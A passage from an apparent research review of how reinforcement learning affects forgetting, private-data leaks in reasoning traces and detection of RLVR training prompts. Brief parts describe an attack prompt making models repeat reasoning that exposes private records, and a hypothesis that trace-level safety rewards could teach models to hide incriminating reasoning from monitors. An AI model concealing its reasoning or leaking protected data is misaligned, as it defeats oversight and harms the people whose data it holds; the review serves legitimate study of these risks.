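| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

After RL on Countdown, the other scores rose slightly on average (a negative loss), although this average could still include a small drop in safety refusals. With a lower learning rate, SFT caused less forgetting, but the model never learned the task as well.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

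Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. The two models are in the opposite order from GRPO's KL penalty, so the starting model's probabilities determine how much each difference counts. The measure needs only prompts from the new task. If it is reliable, a developer can estimate forgetting during training without deciding which old abilities to test.

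KL divergence was studied as a measure of forgetting mainly in a toy setting. A small network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. A single curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and SFT runs, compared with 71% in the language models.

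In the toy setting, KL divergence measured in GRPO's direction predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93, so the choice of direction makes little difference there. Changes in the weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

In the even-or-odd task, two equally accurate models can also differ in how far they have moved from the starting network. Suppose the starting network, given a picture of a 4, assigns 40% probability to the label "4", 9% to "8", 1% to "0" and 50% to odd labels.

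- The closest distribution with no wrong answers drops the odd labels and doubles the rest, giving 80%, 18% and 2%. Its KL divergence from the starting network, taken in GRPO's direction, is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.
- A network that labels every even digit "0" is just as accurate, but its divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$.

The solution a network reaches through SFT depends on the labels. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that keep the network closest to its starting point and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than one trained with RL. In this setting, at least, RL limits forgetting only because it tends to keep the network close to its starting point. Nobody has repeated the test with a language model, where calculating the ideal labels would be far harder.

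RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it shifts probability among answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, RL converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. That solution would keep the correct answers in their original proportions, but in practice long RLVR runs tend to concentrate on a few of them.

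Chen and colleagues report that the predicted link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link on two instruct models trained to absorb new information. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, made up of biomedical questions. Neither result is firm, because there were only six runs for each model and dataset. The evidence for the link, an R² of 0.71 on three tasks and one small model, is also too limited to establish a general law.

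### Why a model's own answers do less damage

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so both teams tried to isolate the one that reduces forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without fresh samples, and with and without learning from wrong answers. Only fresh samples reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. It produced smaller gains than GRPO but still caused far less forgetting than SFT.

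Chen and colleagues then made SFT more like RL by training the model on answers it had generated itself. The model forgot a great deal when it generated these answers only once, before training, but little or nothing when it generated new ones at the start of every pass through the data. With new answers for each pass, it also learned the task about as well as with ordinary SFT. Fresh samples were also what helped a model recall stored facts in the traversal experiment. This feature of RL therefore seems both to protect a model's other abilities and to make stored facts easier to recall.

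Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the traversal experiment, tested this in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* with a task that was new to the models. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces. Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially solved none of the puzzles, but GRPO could still make progress because each correctly placed piece earned partial credit. The table compares GRPO with SFT on three kinds of answers, using two of the older tests, MMMU (college-level questions) and DocVQA (questions about scanned documents).

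| Training | Puzzles solved | MMMU | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.3 | 94.4 |
| GRPO | 75% | 50.0 | 94.4 |
| SFT on bare answers | 80% | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 46.1 | 92.1 |
| SFT on correct answers from the GRPO run | 81% | 48.8 | 93.5 |

The three SFT runs differ mainly in their data, and the one that used the model's own answers did the least damage. The small gap between that run and GRPO may come from SFT's default learning rate, which was ten times higher.

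Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, while RL minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi^*$ is an ideal model that has learned the new task and kept its old abilities. The first divergence is large when the trained model rarely produces outputs that the ideal model would give, and the second is large when it produces outputs that the ideal model wouldn't. One might expect RL to forget more, since it can keep the second divergence small even if the model stops producing some of the ideal model's outputs.

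They simulated SFT and RL with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model being trained had a single peak, SFT forgot slightly less. By the time the model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under SFT and 0.70 under RL. When the model started with two peaks, RL forgot less. It moved the second peak into place and left the first largely alone, while SFT drew probability away from the old peak to cover the new task and lost 0.12 of the overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that in a similar model the RL objective is best satisfied when the old peak keeps its proper weight.

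A language model has many abilities, so the version with two peaks is probably the better analogy. It is imperfect because its old and new peaks belong to one distribution, which RL samples from, while a real model's old abilities mostly appear in response to prompts not used in RL. A model training on arithmetic never samples its answers to history questions, so fresh samples can protect those answers only indirectly, by keeping changes to the shared weights small or harmless.

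### Transfer from mathematics-only training

Huan and colleagues provide the most detailed results on training with mathematics alone. Their RL model is UniReason, which also appears in the discussion of refusals. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups to compare it with its starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and a version trained by SFT on reasoning traces.

| Average score | Before training | SFT on reasoning traces | RL |
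|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. The same contrast appeared among more than 20 released reasoning models. To compare them, Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, this index was +29% for their RL model and −41% for the SFT model.

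The index depends heavily on a few low starting scores. More than half of the RL model's improvement in the last group came from CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so it may have failed to give short answers in the expected format before RL training. Formatting problems may also partly explain the SFT model's collapse. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would have scored far higher.

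IFEval is a clearer test of retention because the starting model already scored 69.2. It scored 70.0 after RL but only 42.3 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also found very little loss after RL on mathematics, and they used instruct models, which have more trained behaviors to lose than a pretrained model does.

### Forgetting over a series of tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that much of this evidence understates forgetting. Older benchmarks may be in a model's pretraining data, which could make the abilities they test unusually hard to lose. The criticism applies to the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor*, which all predate the model.

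They therefore chose five vision-language datasets released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL models on them one after another. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column gives the model's average accuracy across the five tasks, with each measured right after the model learned it. The second gives its average accuracy on all five at the end of training.

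| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −14.1 |
| Continual policy optimisation (CPO), the new method | 69.7% | 67.3% | −2.4 |

RL caused less forgetting than SFT here too, but the model still lost earlier abilities. After GRPO without a KL penalty, it solved 15.3% of the navigation tasks, down from 20.8% before any training. Its average on eleven other benchmarks, which tested abilities that none of the five tasks covered, fell from 59.5 to 53.1. With GSPO, that average fell to 50.9.

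#### Current prompts and older prompts

Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting to the limited scope of GRPO's KL penalty, which covers only prompts from the current task. A model's answers to older prompts can therefore change completely without incurring a penalty.

They prove that the divergence on older prompts does limit forgetting. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the model after the earlier task and $\pi$ the model after further training. Then

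$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the earlier task, $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts and on answers that $\tilde\pi$ writes.

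If rewards run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 200 tokens and the divergence is 0.0001 per token, the success rate can fall by at most $\sqrt{100\times0.0001}=0.1$, or ten points. With 2,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 per token, the limit is 100 points, so the bound allows any fall. The bound therefore identifies the right quantity to control but gives little assurance for models that reason at length.

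This does not refute the finding in *RL's Razor*. Divergence on new prompts can still predict forgetting if training that changes a model's outputs more on those prompts usually changes them more on others. Luo and colleagues accept this divergence as a proxy when the old and new tasks are similar enough. They also say *RL's Razor* attributes RL's low forgetting to the KL penalty, although its experiments used no such penalty.

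A penalty on current prompts can also help. In the table, GRPO with the penalty ends 3.7 points higher than GRPO without it. But Luo and colleagues say that the penalty brought no consistent gain across model sizes and made the models learn less.

#### Protecting the weights that matter

Developers often no longer have the data from earlier tasks, so CPO tries to limit the divergence on older prompts without it. Near the old weights $\tilde\theta$, that divergence is approximately

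$$\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ measures how sensitive the old answers are to weight $k$. Estimating $F_k$ directly would require the old data, so CPO assumes that the weights that moved furthest while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task it adds those weights to a protected set, and during later training it penalises the absolute size of any change to them.

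CPO's final accuracy of 67.3% is 11.4 points above that of GSPO, the best of the other RL methods. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the selection matters. The form of the penalty matters about as much. Penalizing squared changes, as in the formula above, gave 57.4%, so the theory does not fully explain why CPO works. CPO's average on the other benchmarks rose to 64.3, but its score on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday images, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

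#### Related tasks can help each other

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less forgetting in five series of text and visual reasoning tasks. Later training reduced scores on earlier tasks by only 2.5 points on average. They suggest that the tasks share methods of reasoning. For 82% of the task pairs in a series of ten text tasks, the weight changes that would help each task pointed in similar directions, so training on one would usually help the other a little. The tasks within a series were closely related, which may explain why *RL Forgets!* found so much more forgetting.

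In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before each task reduced forgetting, but it also reduced new learning by almost as much. Replaying earlier prompts and having the model write new answers to them worked better. On the ten text tasks, this gave a final average of 63.3%, compared with 49.9% without replay and 47.5% when the model reused answers from an earlier version of itself.

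Mathematics has much less in common with reading an image. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics alone, and its performance on a visual perception task dropped by 7%. Mixing general data into the training prevented the loss. A text-only model has no visual perception to lose, but it may have other abilities just as remote from mathematics.

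### Losses that a steady average hides

A benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training, and training makes it lose 10 of those and gain 10 others. Its score is still 80%, but it now fails 12.5% of the questions it previously answered correctly, and 20 of the 100 answers have changed between right and wrong.

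In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO and repeatedly tested it on 700 validation problems. Accuracy rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, a pattern they call correct-set turnover. Late in training, the model was failing roughly 190 of the 500 or so problems it had solved at some point.

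Once a model has mastered a problem, GRPO stops reinforcing the solution until the model starts to fail again. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the weights.

However, chance must account for part of the count. If the model's success rate on a problem stays at 50%, it will soon solve the problem at least once, and the problem will then count as lost in half of all later tests. Qin and colleagues also found at least one wrong answer in 21% of their later checks on mastered training problems, but this figure has the same weakness. With eight answers per check, a model with a constant success rate of 97% would fail 22% of checks without forgetting anything.

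Their comparisons with a remedy called ReMind are stronger evidence. ReMind keeps a list of mastered problems and periodically puts some back into training, where they make up about 2% of the prompts. It reduced the number of lost problems from about 190 to 155, although the models had solved about the same number at some point. The researchers also sampled 64 answers per problem. Among 292 problems that the original model solved up to half the time, 11.0% were completely forgotten after GRPO, compared with 6.8% after ReMind. At least some of the turnover is therefore real and preventable.

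*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares released text-only models trained on mathematics with their starting points, question by question. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained with RL, improved from 82.0% to 89.8% on MATH-500, though 2.4% of the questions went from right to wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its score rose only from 35.4% to 36.9%. There, 15.7% of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 17% must have gone from wrong to right.

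The GPQA figure resembles the worked example, but much of it may reflect guessing. If two models scored 35.4% and 36.9% and their answers were independent, the first would be right and the second wrong on 22% of the questions. Li and colleagues generated one answer per question by always choosing the most likely next token. This removes random sampling but does not show whether a small change in probability turned a right answer into a wrong one.

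Forgetting can also affect the training tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a long RL run on software engineering tasks in which the developers retired tasks that the model had mastered. Between steps 350 and 500, the model's average reward on the retired tasks fell by about 0.10. On one set, it fell from roughly 0.95 to 0.85. The training statistics did not reveal this decline because they covered only active tasks. More attempts also ended in badly formatted or cut-off output, which earned −1. If a solved task earns 1, this increase can account for at most two fifths of the drop on that set.

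### Facts, skills and mathematics

*RL Forgets!*, the jigsaw experiment and the studies by Phan and Qin and their colleagues mainly concern skills in vision-language models. *Arctic-SWE* concerns programming, and *Beyond Forgetting* concerns reasoning puzzles. Only four of the studies measured what happens to a language model after RL on mathematics alone.

| Study | Starting model | Tests that depend mainly on facts | Tests that depend mainly on skills |
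|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Instruct, 3 billion parameters | MMLU, TruthfulQA | Common sense, instructions, programming |
| Chen and colleagues (Countdown) | Instruct, 1 to 8 billion | MMLU | Instructions, mathematics, safety |
| Huan and colleagues | Pretrained, 14 billion | HeadQA (healthcare exams), part of GPQA | Programming, planning, instructions, reading |
| Li and colleagues | Various, 1.5 billion and up | Part of GPQA | Mathematics |

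These studies suggest that RL on mathematics does little damage to a language model's general skills, at least in fairly short runs on small models. There is less evidence about factual knowledge, but it also suggests little damage. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly report averages that combine facts with skills. In Huan et al., the HeadQA score rose from 37.6 to 40.2 with RL but fell to 34.8 with SFT.

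All of these factual tests except TruthfulQA are usually multiple-choice, so a model can pass by recognising an answer it could not produce unaided. They also cover widely published knowledge. None of the four studies tested facts that appeared only once or twice in pretraining, which may be much easier to lose. The MMLU check in the Enron test has the same limitations.

If RL on mathematics leaves most of a model's stored knowledge in place, it probably also leaves memorised private data, such as addresses. A developer who wants to remove this data cannot count on further RL training to erase it.

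## Leaks through the reasoning text and leaks of the training prompts

Developers can test whether a model discloses private data that remains after RL training by asking for the data and reading the final answers, but this test misses two kinds of disclosure. A reasoning trace can contain details that the final answer leaves out. RLVR also changes how a model responds to the prompts it trained on, so outsiders can sometimes tell which prompts a developer used.

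Leaks in reasoning traces seem to come mainly from reasoning itself, however the model was trained to reason. RL does leave signs of which prompts were used in training, but current tests detect them only moderately well.

### Private details in the trace

Most research on this problem concerns data in the prompt, not data stored in the weights. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested models as personal assistants that hold a user's details. The study used 20 invented profiles, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions, and paired every detail with eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. In each of the 4,160 resulting cases, a model had to decide whether to share the detail. The prompt also told the model to write placeholders in its reasoning trace instead of the real values.

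The reasoning models almost never followed that instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces, and the other seven models did so in about 1% or less. Six of the eight wrote at least one private detail in roughly half of their traces. In about three quarters of the leaks that the researchers classified by hand, the model had stated the detail while reasoning about whether to share it.

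In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found the same problem with other people's records. The prompt described an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or tax office, and included three invented records and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. When the user asked for someone else's data, 3–49% of replies, depending on the model, revealed the protected details in the trace but not in the final answer. Thinking reduced leaks in Qwen3-8B's final answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in the trace, the answer or both. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference in any model.

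The harm depends on who can read the trace. Anyone who runs an open model can see it, while many commercial services show users only a summary. Hiding the trace helps, but the text may still end up in logs, and it can reach the user in other ways:

- The models that Green and colleagues tested sometimes carried on reasoning in the final answer, on average in 5.6% of cases.
- When an attacker added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, the models revealed at least one more private detail than under a similar attack on the prompt in 24.7% of cases. All the models were open, so this rate may not apply to commercial services.
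- Some systems keep earlier traces in the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record after the first reply and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, but most other models almost never did.

A final answer can also give away private information without stating it. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3-32B with thinking on refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. If half of the people in the records have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the person has one from 50% to 75%. The reasoning traces show that the model looked up the diagnosis before it decided whether to refuse.

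### RL or longer output

Green and colleagues also varied the length of the traces without changing the weights. If a model tried to stop early, they inserted a phrase such as "But, wait" to make it continue. As the traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while leaks in the final answers fell by about 10. Longer traces can therefore disclose more private data without further training, although the inserted phrases may also have contributed by making the models reconsider.

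How a model was trained to reason seems to matter less. Private data appeared in 51–54% of the traces from four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55% for QwQ-32B, another model trained with RL. The highest rate (78%, from s1.1) and the lowest (19%, from s1) both came from SFT models.

Apertus, an open Swiss model family, allows a more direct test because its developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter version exposed protected data in 88% of replies after SFT, before any RLVR, and in 87% to 91% of replies at later stages. RLVR did not cause this exposure, though the rate was already too high to rise much.

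RLVR seemed to increase one kind of leak in final answers. Otroshi Shahreza gave the models a wrong value for another person's social security number or diagnosis and asked them to correct it. With thinking off, the smaller Apertus model disclosed protected data in 71% of these cases after SFT, 82% after RLVR and 97% after preference tuning. In the 70-billion-parameter version, RLVR raised the rate from 84% to 96%. The RLVR prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and other checkable tasks, but not safety. Rewarding correct answers may have made the models more likely to correct a mistake even when the correction was confidential, but this explanation is untested. Because the training mixed several kinds of task, the results also don't show whether mathematics caused the increase.

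RLVR can also contribute to leaks indirectly by teaching models to write long reasoning traces. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so this training does not discourage a model from including private details in its reasoning.

### Secrets stored in the weights

Hopkins, Khullar and Roger, in *Overthinking* (2026), studied secrets that models had learned through fine-tuning. In one case, a model had learned to give clues about the word "gold" without ever saying it. The researchers took the difference between the weights of a reasoning model and those of its instruct counterpart, then applied more of it:

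$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{instruct}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{instruct}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary reasoning model, and setting it to 2 doubles the change. For an 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the change raised disclosure of the word from 3.1% to 25.5% with the best of several ways to spread the change across layers. More than half of the leaks appeared only in the trace. Random weight changes of the same size did not increase disclosure of this secret, but they increased disclosure about as much as the reasoning change did for two of the four secrets tested.

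This suggests that the weight changes behind reasoning can make a model reveal information stored in its weights as well as information in the prompt. But the models had learned to reason by distillation from another model, not through RLVR, and the large increase occurred only when the researchers exaggerated the weight changes. Planted secrets may also behave differently from data memorised in pretraining. A model could write a memorised email address in its trace and then withhold it from the answer, but none of these three studies tested that.

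### Hazardous knowledge in the trace

When asked a legitimate question on a sensitive topic, a model can also reveal dangerous technical knowledge in its trace that the user never asked for, without recognising the risk. *More Sail than Ballast* (ICML 2026) calls this unintended elicitation. In one example, a question about the chemical background of a weapon led models to analyse how to make it. The paper reports that the problem was common among current reasoning models on a benchmark built to test for it, and attributes it to their strong multi-step reasoning.

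For openly harmful requests, the problem seems to be concentrated in a few models. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each and scored both traces and answers for harm, from 1 to 5, on twenty safety principles. They counted a leak when the trace scored at least 4 on any principle and the answer scored below 4 on all twenty. In every model, the traces were more harmful on average than the answers, but by at most 0.028 points. Three small models accounted for most of the serious failures, and two of them had learned to reason through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

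*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that most frontier models rarely produced harmful reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts. When they did, the final answer usually became more harmful too, so checking the answer would often have revealed the problem.

Developers can extend the reward to the reasoning trace. To fix the problem, *More Sail than Ballast* generates many questions that trigger it, then trains the model with a reward that puts safety first but also covers helpfulness and faithful reasoning. This improved safety and reduced needless refusals. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a simpler score, with half a point if the trace identifies all the main risks and half a point if it contains nothing harmful. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a higher reward the earlier the trace recognises the harm, and none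 if it never does. A model trained with such rewards might learn to leave incriminating reasoning out of its trace without behaving any better, which would make the trace less useful for monitoring.

### Testing whether a prompt was in the training set

A model trained with RLVR can also leak information about its training prompts. Good problems with reliable checks are valuable, so a company may want to know whether someone trained a model on its private collection. Testing for this is called membership inference. After SFT, researchers can check whether the model gives the reference answer an unusually high probability. This check works poorly after RLVR because the model isn't trained on reference solutions.

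*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried 13 versions of these older tests on models trained with RLVR. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training prompt above a random prompt from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the older tests scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

Their own method compares the trained model with its starting model:

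1. Sample several answers to the prompt from each model. Four to eight are enough.
2. Check the answers and record each model's success rate.
3. Measure how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the starting model's, using the trained model's answers.
4. Combine these measurements with a classifier trained on prompts whose membership is known.

The main measure in the third step is the average over tokens of $\rho-\log\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the trained one. If both models give a token the same probability, $\rho$ is 1 and the token's value is zero. If training has raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the value is about 0.19.

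The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 instruct models on competition mathematics and took the training and comparison prompts from the same collection. The table gives the AUC for all problems and for three groups.

| Model and algorithm | All problems | Always solved, before and after | Never solved, before or after | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.713 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
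| 3 billion, DAPO | 0.834 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.912 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| 7 billion, DAPO | 0.819 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.937 |

The test was hardly better than guessing on problems the model had already mastered. GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when all the sampled answers are correct, so training on such problems changes the model too little for the test to detect reliably. The test also raised false alarms on easy problems outside the training set, because training on similar problems had improved the model's answers to them.

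The results probably overstate how well the test would work in practice. The full training run made 60 passes through the data, and early in training the test did little better than chance. An auditor also needs the weights of both models, a way to check answers, and examples of known training prompts. Liu and colleagues still reached an AUC above 0.7 with public data in place of those examples, but only when they chose the data and training recipe carefully.

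### Reasoning that converges

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, propose a test for whether a model was trained on a given problem. The test needs only sampled answers and relies on RLVR's tendency to concentrate probability on a few solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for about six passes over the training problems, then grouped its answers to each problem by shared reasoning steps. About 45% of the training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of the unseen problems. Answers to unseen problems also became more alike during training, but less so.

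The test samples 32 answers to a prompt and computes the edit distance between every pair, roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. It then takes each answer's distance to the answer closest to it and averages the ten smallest. A low average suggests that the prompt was in the training set.

A small example shows why the test uses nearest neighbours. Suppose a model gives four answers to a training problem, two by one method and two by another. The distance between answers is 0.1 within the first pair, 0.3 within the second, and 0.8 across pairs. On an unseen problem, all distances are 0.7.

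- The average over all pairs is 0.6 for the training problem and 0.7 for the unseen one, so they look similar.
- The average of the two smallest nearest-neighbour distances is 0.1 for the training problem and 0.7 for the unseen one.

Across eight models, the test reached an average AUC of 0.70, against 0.60 for the best older method. It did better on mathematics (0.80) than on code (0.69) in a model trained on both. It also detected prompts used to distil an RL-trained model into another model (AUC 0.76), so the convergence can pass to a model trained by SFT.

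Part of this accuracy may reflect how hard the problems were rather than whether they were used in training. For the four publicly released RLVR models, the unseen problems came from different collections than the training problems, including some very hard competitions, and answers to harder problems may vary more. In four tests with better controls, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. Liu and colleagues avoided this weakness by drawing both sets of problems from the same source.

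### Membership and content

Both tests only score a candidate prompt that the auditor already has, so neither recovers a training prompt. Rewording the prompts barely changed the convergence test's AUC (0.71 instead of 0.72), so a positive result does not establish the exact wording used in training.

Searching through many candidates would not work well either. Liu and colleagues detected 8.4% of the training prompts of their 7-billion-parameter GRPO model at a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If an attacker tested 10,000 candidates, of which 100 had been in the training set, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 10. The actual false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because they had only about 500 test problems, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

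Membership can still be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model on questions about its patients, confirming that a question about a named person was in the training set could reveal that the person was a patient. Neither team tested short factual questions like these. The convergence test might work poorly on them, because a model that knows a fact may give nearly the same short answer every time, whether or not the question was in its RL training.

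## How to test for unintended changes in disclosure

To show that training made a model disclose more, researchers need to compare its answers to the same questions before and after training. They also need to distinguish better recall from better guessing, weaker refusals, more attempts and chance. Zhang and Mireshghallah did part of this in the Enron test, using decoys, two kinds of probe and a filter for guessable addresses. But they did not compare RL on facts with any other training, and they chose each checkpoint by the score they were reporting. A stronger test would require more planning and training runs, but hardly any new techniques.

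### The steps in order

1. Write down the plan before training: the targets, the prompts, the number of samples, the temperature, the token limit and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Remove targets that someone could guess from the prompt.
3. Add decoys.
4. Run targeted and free-recall probes on the starting model, then run the same probes on every trained model.
5. Sort the responses into correct addresses, wrong addresses, safety refusals and abstentions.
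6. Search the reasoning traces as well as the final answers.
7. Compare the results person by person, and repeat the training with other random seeds.

The plan has to come first because every choice that researchers make after seeing results gives chance another opportunity to look like an effect.

Every model should get the same prompts, number of samples, temperature and token limit. When Tu and colleagues retested published mathematics models under uniform conditions, averaging 32 single answers, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with its published score of 46.7%. A gap that large could hide a change in disclosure or be mistaken for one.

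It also helps to draw more samples than the main measure requires. If a person's address appears in $c$ of $n$ samples, the estimate of recall@k for that person is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For an address that appears in 2 of 100 samples, recall@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.19. With ten samples, the same address would score either 0 or 1. Researchers can also use the larger sample to plot recall against $k$ and see whether training helps only people who ask a few times or also those who ask a hundred times.

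Because the Enron decoys could not detect most invented addresses, researchers should also include invented people with ordinary names and count how often the model offers any address for them. To measure guessing, they could create addresses for other invented names using the real targets' naming patterns, then count how often the model's answers match exactly. The model has never seen these people, so every match must be a guess.

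The choice of probe also matters, because a model that passes one kind can evidently fail another. Many developers test memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage correctly. Google's VaultGemma, whose training method limits the influence of any single example, had a memorisation rate of 0% on such a test. Yet simple requests for personal information produced externally verifiable details in 1% of 200 queries. That is only about two cases, and the model may have guessed the details.

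Sorting responses into separate categories makes it easier to explain a change:

| Response | What an increase after training suggests |
|---|---|
| Correct address | More disclosure, from better recall, better guessing or more attempts |
| Wrong address | More attempts or more invention |
| Safety refusal ("I can't share private contact details") | More caution about privacy |
| Abstention ("I don't know her address") | More caution about being wrong |
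| Evasive or empty response | Possibly a disguised refusal, which a list of phrases would miss |

In free recall, precision (the share of listed addresses that are real) shows whether a longer list reflects more knowledge or only more invention.

Zhang and Mireshghallah ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so there were no reasoning traces to search. A developer who plans to release a model with thinking on should test it that way and report separately how often an address appears in the trace, in the answer and in either. The token limit also has to be higher than the 512 tokens used in the targeted Enron probe, which could cut off a reasoning model before it answers.

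### How much the prompt gives away

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo and colleagues attribute most reported leaks to clues in the prompt. They developed a way to measure those clues, and argue that a correct answer is good evidence of memorisation only if the prompt reveals little of that answer. They call memorisation that meets this condition cue-resistant memorisation.

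Their overlap score starts by putting the prompt $p$ and the target $s$ into lower case and deleting everything except letters and digits. It then finds the longest string that appears in both and divides its length by the length of the target:

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

For an email address, they calculate this separately for the local part $\ell$ (before the @ sign) and the domain $d$ (after it, without an ending such as ".com"), and take an average weighted by length:

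$$c_{\text{email}}=\frac{|\ell|\,c(\ell,p)+|d|\,c(d,p)}{|\ell|+|d|}$$

Suppose Maria Lindqvist, an invented person, works for Norvale, an invented company. The table gives the score for each of two possible addresses, with and without the company's name in the prompt.

| Prompt | Local part | Domain | Overlap, local part | Overlap, domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email address of Maria Lindqvist is | maria.lindqvist | norvale | 14/14 | 2/7 | 0.76 |
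| The email address of Maria Lindqvist is | mlq27 | norvale | 1/5 | 2/7 | 0.25 |
| The Norvale email address of Maria Lindqvist is | maria.lindqvist | norvale | 14/14 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| The Norvale email address of Maria Lindqvist is | mlq27 | norvale | 1/5 | 7/7 | 0.67 |

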